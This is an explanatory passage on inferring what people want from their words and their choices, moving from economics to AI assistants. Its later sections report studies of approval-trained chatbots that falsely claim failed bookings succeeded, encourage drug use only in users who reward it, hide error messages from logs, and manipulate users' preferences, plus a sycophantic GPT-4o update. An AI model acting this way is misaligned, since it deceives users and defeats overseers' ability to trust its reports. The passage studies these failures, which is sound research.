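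An explanation given after a choice gives an observer little evidence beyond the choice itself. Suppose people always defend a face they chose, and defend one they didn't choose 74% of the time. Hearing a defence then multiplies the odds that they chose the face by less than 1.4. An observer that treats the explanation as independent of the choice will count much of the same evidence twice.

But people may fail to notice a swap because they hardly cared which face they got, or they may notice and be too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating. The experiments also can't show which face a participant preferred. They show that people's accounts of minor choices are easy to change, but nobody has tested this with a choice as important as that of a spouse.

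### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the offer is real. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists long saw this bias as reason enough to reject surveys of preferences, except for valuing things that people care about without using, such as wilderness.

The size of the bias varies widely. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pooled 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that hypothetical payments were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt) combined 115 results from 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average overstatement of about 21%. An earlier analysis of 28 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy,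 Allen and colleagues), found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35, with a few very large values. A few such values can raise the mean far above the median. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.35 and 7 have a median of 1.35 but a mean of 3.15.

If everyone overstated everything by the same factor, an observer could still rank a person's wants correctly, just as it can with a wrong β. But overstatement may also change how strongly people seem to respond to an incentive. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), researchers asked people to share their purchase data. They offered some a small bonus and asked others whether they would share if offered one.

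| Bonus | Shared their data | Said they would share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 72.0% | 78.1% |
| 20 cents | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| 50 cents | 83.0% | 79.2% |

The two columns have nearly the same average, 77% and 79%, but raising the bonus from 5 to 50 cents increased actual sharing by 11 percentage points and stated sharing by only 1. A second version of the request, which was more transparent about the data, gave a similar result. An observer that relied on the statements would conclude that these people cared far less about money than their behaviour suggests. The method may explain some of the gap, because the hypothetical answers came from people who had not been offered a bonus, about three-quarters of whom had agreed to share anyway.

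*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) argues that real and hypothetical choices can agree on average but still respond differently when conditions change. It therefore recommends that experimenters keep using real stakes.

Accuracy also depends on what the choice is about. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reviews studies of delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. People discounted real and hypothetical rewards similarly when the reward was money or food. But in one study, smokers discounted real cigarettes more steeply than hypothetical ones. Perhaps people can predict their patience better for money than for something they crave, though a single study is weak evidence for that.

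Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, reviewed 172 articles that used such warnings and looked closely at 12 that had tested their effect. Of these 12, three found that warnings reduced the bias, and four had mixed results. In one experiment with apples, a warning lowered the amounts people said they would pay, but the reduction was significant for only one feature of the apples and didn't remove the bias.

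An observer also cannot correct every figure by dividing it by a standard factor. *An integrated field method combining auction elicitation, health information, sensory tasting* describes a rice auction in which the researchers told bidders they would have to pay, then waived payment after the draw. Because nobody had recorded whether the bidders expected to pay, the researchers could not tell whether the bids were too high or too low.

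All of this research assumes that the payment is correct and that any gap between it and the statement is an error in the statement. Suppose a woman says she would give 30 dollars to protect a wetland, but gives 10 when a collector comes to the door. She may have exaggerated, or she may have been short of cash that day. The studies measure the gap between what people say and what they pay, and neither directly shows how much they care.

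### Saying what others want to hear

Most surveys about prices are private, and people aren't punished for their answers. The economist Timur Kuran studied statements that others can punish in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), which made the term "preference falsification" well known. In Kuran's account, what a person says in public depends on the outcome they want, how others will treat them for saying it, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. The concern with how others will react resembles the pleasing term in the polite-speaker formula, but here the audience is a whole society and the penalties can include prison.

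Because each person's risk depends on what others say, small private differences can produce very different public statements. In one of Kuran's examples, ten people dislike their government, and each will say so publicly once a certain share of the group has. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person speaks out, bringing open opposition to 10%, and nobody follows. If one person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, that person also speaks out, bringing opposition to 20%, which is enough for the next person, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken out.

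An observer that counted statements would find one opponent in the first case and nine in the second, although only one person has changed, and only slightly. The observer would also be wrong to treat the nine statements as independent evidence.

Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germans were asked whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The answers are indirect evidence of falsification, because they show that people misjudged one another, not that any particular person lied. Respondents may also have misremembered what they had expected.

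People falsify their actions for the same reasons they falsify their speech, which limits Taylor's remedy of judging what people want by what they pursue instead of what they say. The Czech writer Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in the shop window to avoid trouble. An observer using inverse planning would take the sign as evidence that the greengrocer supports the party, unless it knew that he could get into trouble for not displaying it. The observer might learn more by asking him in private.

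### What users say about their feeds

Social media companies choose posts mainly by predicting what users will click, share or reply to. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The second set took into account users' choices about whom to follow. Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they described its tone and how it made them feel, then said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

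The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary. The algorithm's tweets scored 0.47 higher for anger and 0.24 higher for hostility towards the other political side than tweets in the recent set. Users felt worse about that side after reading them. They liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less than those in the recent set, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

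Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what users say they want in general, but a poor one for politics. But these differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also said what they wanted after answering questions about anger and hostility, which may have influenced their answers.

Embarrassment at wanting angry political tweets might lead users to say they don't want them, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Milli and colleagues ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated wishes and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, though people who wanted to look fair-minded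 would probably have rejected those too. So the stated wishes may be sincere but not good for political debate. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side that users were willing to read.

A newer study suggests that part of the conflict lies in how the platform interprets behaviour. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The table shows the correlations for users' own behaviour over the following day.

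| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Following, liking and reposting agreed fairly well with what people said they valued, but replying didn't. People often reply to a post because they object to it, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a woman replies to a post to condemn it, and the platform shows her more posts like it. Her behaviour agrees with her statements, and the mistake is in an observation model that counts every reply as approval.

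The evidence about replies is limited, because only 149 participants supplied usable engagement data and replies made up about 7% of the 961 events, or roughly 65. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch. Both studies also used another kind of statement as the standard for judging the algorithm, so neither could have shown that the users' statements were wrong.

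### When choices are the worse guide

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish the preferences that would explain people's choices from those that represent their real interests. They list five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: the person accepts a default instead of choosing, the decision is complicated, the person has little experience of it, someone is marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits come at different times. All five can apply when someone is saving for retirement.

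At one large American company, 49% of recently hired employees were saving in the retirement plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 would infer a slight dislike of the plan in the first case and a preference for it of 1.8 units in the second. Automatic enrolment is unlikely to have changed what employees wanted for their retirement.

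Statements can show what people want when their behaviour doesn't. In a survey that Choi, Laibson and colleagues published in 2002, 68 of every 100 employees said they were saving too little for retirement. Of these, 24 planned to raise their contributions within two months, but only 3 did so within four. The employees were poor at predicting their own behaviour, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what they wanted. When another company required new employees to choose whether to enrol in its retirement savings plan, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. Requiring a choice brought people's behaviour closer to what employees in the survey said they wanted.

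People also sometimes take steps to make themselves do what they say they want. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. 28% accepted, although the account paid no extra interest. Someone whose behaviour already matched their words would have little reason to accept. However, most customers declined, and some who accepted may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives asking for money.

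Even without temptation, choices can mislead when they depend on something an observer can't see. If expensive restaurants tend to have better food, which diners can taste but an observer can't, the diners may seem to enjoy paying high prices. A survey can avoid this problem by asking which of two identical meals at different prices people prefer. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* suggests using both kinds of data, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It also notes that earlier work of this kind had to restrict how far the preferences behind statements could differ from those behind choices. That restriction is another assumption about human error that doesn't come from the data.

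Some of what people value may not fit into a ranking of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or dignity, and that some values have no common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. If the two options were equal in value to her, a slightly higher salary should lead her to take the job. If she still can't decide, a Boltzmann observer will conclude that she hardly cares about money. She could explain that she does care about it, but a raise doesn't help her compare a career with a duty to her father.

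When what people endorse conflicts with what they do, either may be the better guide for an AI. Endorsement is a good guide for a smoker who wants to quit and has tried five times. But consider a student who has told her parents for years that she wants to be a doctor and has come to believe it, yet spends every free hour painting. Her statement is sincere, but her behaviour may be better evidence of what she wants. People are most likely to endorse a view insincerely, or after pressure they no longer notice, when they feel they ought to hold it.

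### Which statements deserve more weight

A person's statement of what they want deserves more weight than their explanation of a past choice or their forecast of what they will do. The stocking and choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on the explanations, and the retirement survey casts doubt on the forecasts. A student who says "I want to finish the paper" gives better evidence of what she wants than one who says "I was too busy" or "I'll start tomorrow".

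The listener matters too, because politeness makes a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker wants. An observer may learn little about what a student wants from her answer to her supervisor, and much more from her answer in an anonymous survey. The observer could estimate the difference by comparing public and private answers to the same question. The comparison would detect lies told to please a listener, but not a belief that the student has adopted to please her parents. It also assumes that the AI asking the question hasn't influenced the answer.

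Answers about familiar things and specific trade-offs are probably more reliable than general declarations, and more reliable still when the answer has consequences. An assistant can create consequences by acting on the answer. For example, it can tell the student that it will block her games for the evening if she says "yes". She could still say "yes" falsely to impress someone, but she would have to give up the games.

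The statements that give the strongest evidence of what people want are those they back by giving something up. Suppose the student asks the assistant, unprompted, to lock her phone every morning until she has written a page. If she would make this request 30% of the time when she wants to finish and 1% of the time when she doesn't, it multiplies the odds that she wants to finish by 30. This more than offsets the week of delay, which divided those odds by 20, and raises the probability from 5% to 60%.

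## When the AI can influence what people say

People misstate what they want when others pressure them, and an AI that listens to them can add pressure of its own. Suppose the student's assistant spends a week telling her that only quitters abandon papers, and she then asks it to lock her phone until she has written a page. Her request is weaker evidence that she wants to finish the paper than if the assistant had said nothing, and an assistant that ignores its own influence will be too sure that she does. If it is also rewarded whenever it does what she seems to want, it may gain more by changing what she says than by helping her.

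### A dispute about forced answers

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, a person and an AI try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to infer it while acting. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that this gives the AI a motive to manipulate the person. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether to deliver a parcel to someone's home or office, and the office trip uses more energy. If its goal is to deliver wherever the person says when asked, the robot has a reason to make the person say "home".

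In the comments, Armstrong gave the example of someone who says they are very happy while being threatened with a gun. A sensible model of people implies that the person is lying, but a model that assumes people are always rational implies that they enjoy being threatened this way.

Two commenters, paulfchristiano and jessicata, replied that the AI in CIRL learns about a reward function that was fixed before the AI did anything. Statements are evidence about this function and can't change it. A Bayesian's belief about a fixed fact is a martingale, which means that its expected future belief equals its current belief, whatever the Bayesian does. The AI learns nothing from an answer if it knows that its threat will produce that answer, and if it doesn't know this, it has no reason to make the threat.

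jessicata illustrated this with an AI that could give someone heroin. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, and expects them to report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had any. Heroin is worth 5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't. The AI therefore expects to hear "I like it" 44% of the time, which would raise its probability from 40% to 73%. It expects to hear the opposite 56% of the time, which would lower the probability to 14%. The average of the two, weighted by how often it expects each answer, is exactly 40%. Giving the heroin has an expected value of −1 and makes the answer no more informative, so the AI doesn't do it.

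A constant average doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation, though. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it normally gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other colour wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the swap doesn't change the average. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

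Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, uninfluenceable learning, in which the reward function depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Suppose a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child can't control. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

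### Where the fixed-target reply fails

In the heroin example, the AI uses the same model to predict the person's answer and to interpret it. Suppose instead that it accurately predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, but interprets answers using a separate speaker model in which they are still 80% reliable. The AI is now certain that it will hear "I like it" if it gives the heroin, which would put its estimate at 73%. By that estimate, the heroin is worth about 2.3 to the person, so the AI gives it.

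jessicata worked out a design of this kind while trying to reconstruct the argument, and objected that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values. paulfchristiano likewise allowed that manipulation could arise if designers fixed a rule for interpreting observations directly, but doubted that they would. Yet training a chatbot on users' approval comes close to this. The rule that a thumbs-up means a good answer stays fixed, while the training process finds out by trial and error what gets a thumbs-up.

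Armstrong considered a different design, in which the AI assumes that people always act rationally. It correctly predicts that a person forced to take heroin will want more, and infers that the person likes heroin once forced to take it. So the AI gives them heroin. This doesn't shift its beliefs, because it held this view before it acted. The martingale argument shows that a Bayesian can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, but those beliefs may still be wrong from the start.

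The reply also assumes that the AI can't change what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant can efficiently learn to get, in the long run, at least 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences respond to earlier rounds.

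### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They took a small language model that had already been through safety training, let it talk to simulated users, retrained it on the ratings and repeated the process.

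In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as taking drugs and rewarded the model for encouraging them, and within a few rounds it learned to do so.

Real users wouldn't all reward such answers, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in the second setting responsive to them. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. This pattern earns the most approval, and it is hard to detect because almost every conversation looks fine. The retrained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

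Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second language model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

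Language models played all the users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Other research suggests that people are open to such influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots with hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, and others in which they measurably changed people's beliefs while giving everyday advice. Researchers gave those chatbots their aims, whereas Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it.

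### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It makes users' approval weaker evidence that an answer was good, and it can also affect what they say next. If the student wonders whether to drop her paper and the assistant tells her that this sounds wise, she may sound more certain about dropping it next time.

Many researchers blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers infer a reward function from people's choices between answers and train a language model to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias in those choices can grow. In an idealised version of the training, the model's new probabilities are

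P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(k × reward of the answer)

where k measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and a bias in people's choices gives each agreeing answer 0.5 more reward than a correction. With k at 2, the model agrees 54% of the time after training, and with k at 4, 76%. If it had agreed only 1% of the time at first, the figures would be 2.7% and 6.9%. Training therefore amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

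Other recent work finds that much of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

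In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating deference to a claim that comes with a question from giving way when a user objects to an answer. Models defer to such claims even before developers train them as assistants, and they already defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these early models mostly keep their answer when a user objects without offering another. Every later version tested gave way more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, so they seem to be complying rather than weighing evidence.

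People's choices are also less biased towards agreement than critics of RLHF often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across three datasets, and was often largest where the user was right. Telling models about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

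Feedback training is therefore one of several causes of sycophancy, and it was not the main one in these open models. This gives little reassurance about training on live users, because the open models learned from prepared pairs of answers, while the model in the booking experiment could keep trying new ways to please people and learn from their reactions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

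The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

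The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a group as small as the 2% in the simulations would have been 10 million people. The case shows that approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

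### Judging what one can't see

The users with the failed bookings gave honest ratings. They were pleased because they believed they had a ticket. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by applying the Boltzmann formula to what people believe happened instead of what actually happened. In one example, an AI is supposed to install software, and a person judges the AI's work from a log. The AI can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the installation may have failed or the AI may never have attempted it.

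Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the person, an openly reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. Reporting errors is then worth 0.5 on average and hiding them is worth 0. But if the person thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means no attempt was made, the log looks worth −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.7 on average, so training favours it. Reporting errors would look better only if the person put the chance of a concealed failure above 83%.

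Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the AI wastes effort on looking good. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done. Lang and colleagues proved that AI behaviour that looks best to the person but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with the best behaviour. The proof assumes that each course of events can produce only one record.

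If the AI knows what the person believes, it can interpret the ratings better. Ordinary training failed in four simulated cases. Training that took the person's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of them, though in one it did so by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had been set to hide errors, so it was impossible to tell from the ratings how much the person would have minded that setting.

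Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval taught the robot the wrong behaviour. An AI that knew what the viewers believed could have concluded that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

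Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", each with a strength. The value of what the person thinks happened is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. We can infer what the person likes only if the beliefs vary enough. If people think every grasp they see is also gentle, we can't tell from their ratings whether they care about grasping or gentleness. Nobody can list all the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré suggest building a broader set from a large AI model's internal representations. The proposal is theoretical, and it assumes that the model's concepts can be translated into the person's.

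### Preferences that the AI changes

Even an AI that models people's beliefs correctly can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. Seeing it makes him a believer, and each later one is worth +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment gets a total of +100 after three steps, which is better than leaving him alone. By then Bob sincerely says that he likes the material, so checking his honesty would not reveal the problem.

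Judging everything by a person's first preferences has its own problems. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him believing in them, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into becoming a poet and keep him in that life.

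They compared eight possible goals for an AI and found that each either allows influence people might object to or makes the AI too cautious. One of the more cautious goals permits a plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only plan that meets this condition is doing nothing. Making the AI less far-sighted doesn't reliably help either, because the benefits of clickbait are immediate and the harms come later.

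No formula can settle which version of Bob to serve, because the same numbers could describe someone who dislikes opera until a friend takes them to one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preferences as something that people build and revise through experience, including their interactions with AI. This describes people better than a fixed reward function does, but it makes it harder to say what an AI should try to infer.

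### Which remedies help

An AI can account for its own influence by including its actions in the observation model, P(words | R, what the AI did). If a person with a gun to their head says "I'm happy" 99% of the time whether or not it is true, the statement doesn't change the odds that they are happy, so the AI learns nothing by making threats. This correction works for obvious pressure, but the effect of a flattering tone or a leading question is harder to estimate. A developer could measure it by withholding the assistant's advice from a random group of users and comparing what the two groups say they want. But if the assistant manipulated only 2% of users, the average answer might hardly change.

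Asking before acting gives the AI an answer that its later actions can't have affected. Bob could have refused the conspiracy theories before he saw any. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a version of the assistance game in which the AI can also defer to the person instead of choosing an action itself. Deferring helps less when people have turned to the AI because they can't tell which options are good. Asking first also gives earlier wishes priority over later ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Both requests are clear, but the assistant still has to decide which to follow.

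Armstrong and colleagues propose using the answer a person would have given if the AI had followed a fixed default policy. This makes the learning uninfluenceable, so the AI has nothing to gain from steering the person's reply. But the AI has to predict an answer that nobody gave, and it would disregard good influence too. If the student changes her mind because the assistant points out a deadline she had missed, her new answer is probably the better guide to her values.

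Uncertainty about honesty limits how far the AI can be misled by answers it may have caused. Suppose the assistant allows a 10% chance that its own pressure would make the student say she wants to finish, however often it asks and whatever she really wants. Her answers can then raise the odds that she wants to finish by at most a factor of 10, even if she repeats them a hundred times. This limit is only as reliable as the 10% estimate, which the assistant has to make from cases where it knows how much it influenced people.

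All these remedies apply to an AI that calculates how much evidence a statement provides. A model trained to win approval doesn't calculate this, so its developers have to judge it by something other than approval, as OpenAI's expert testers tried to do.
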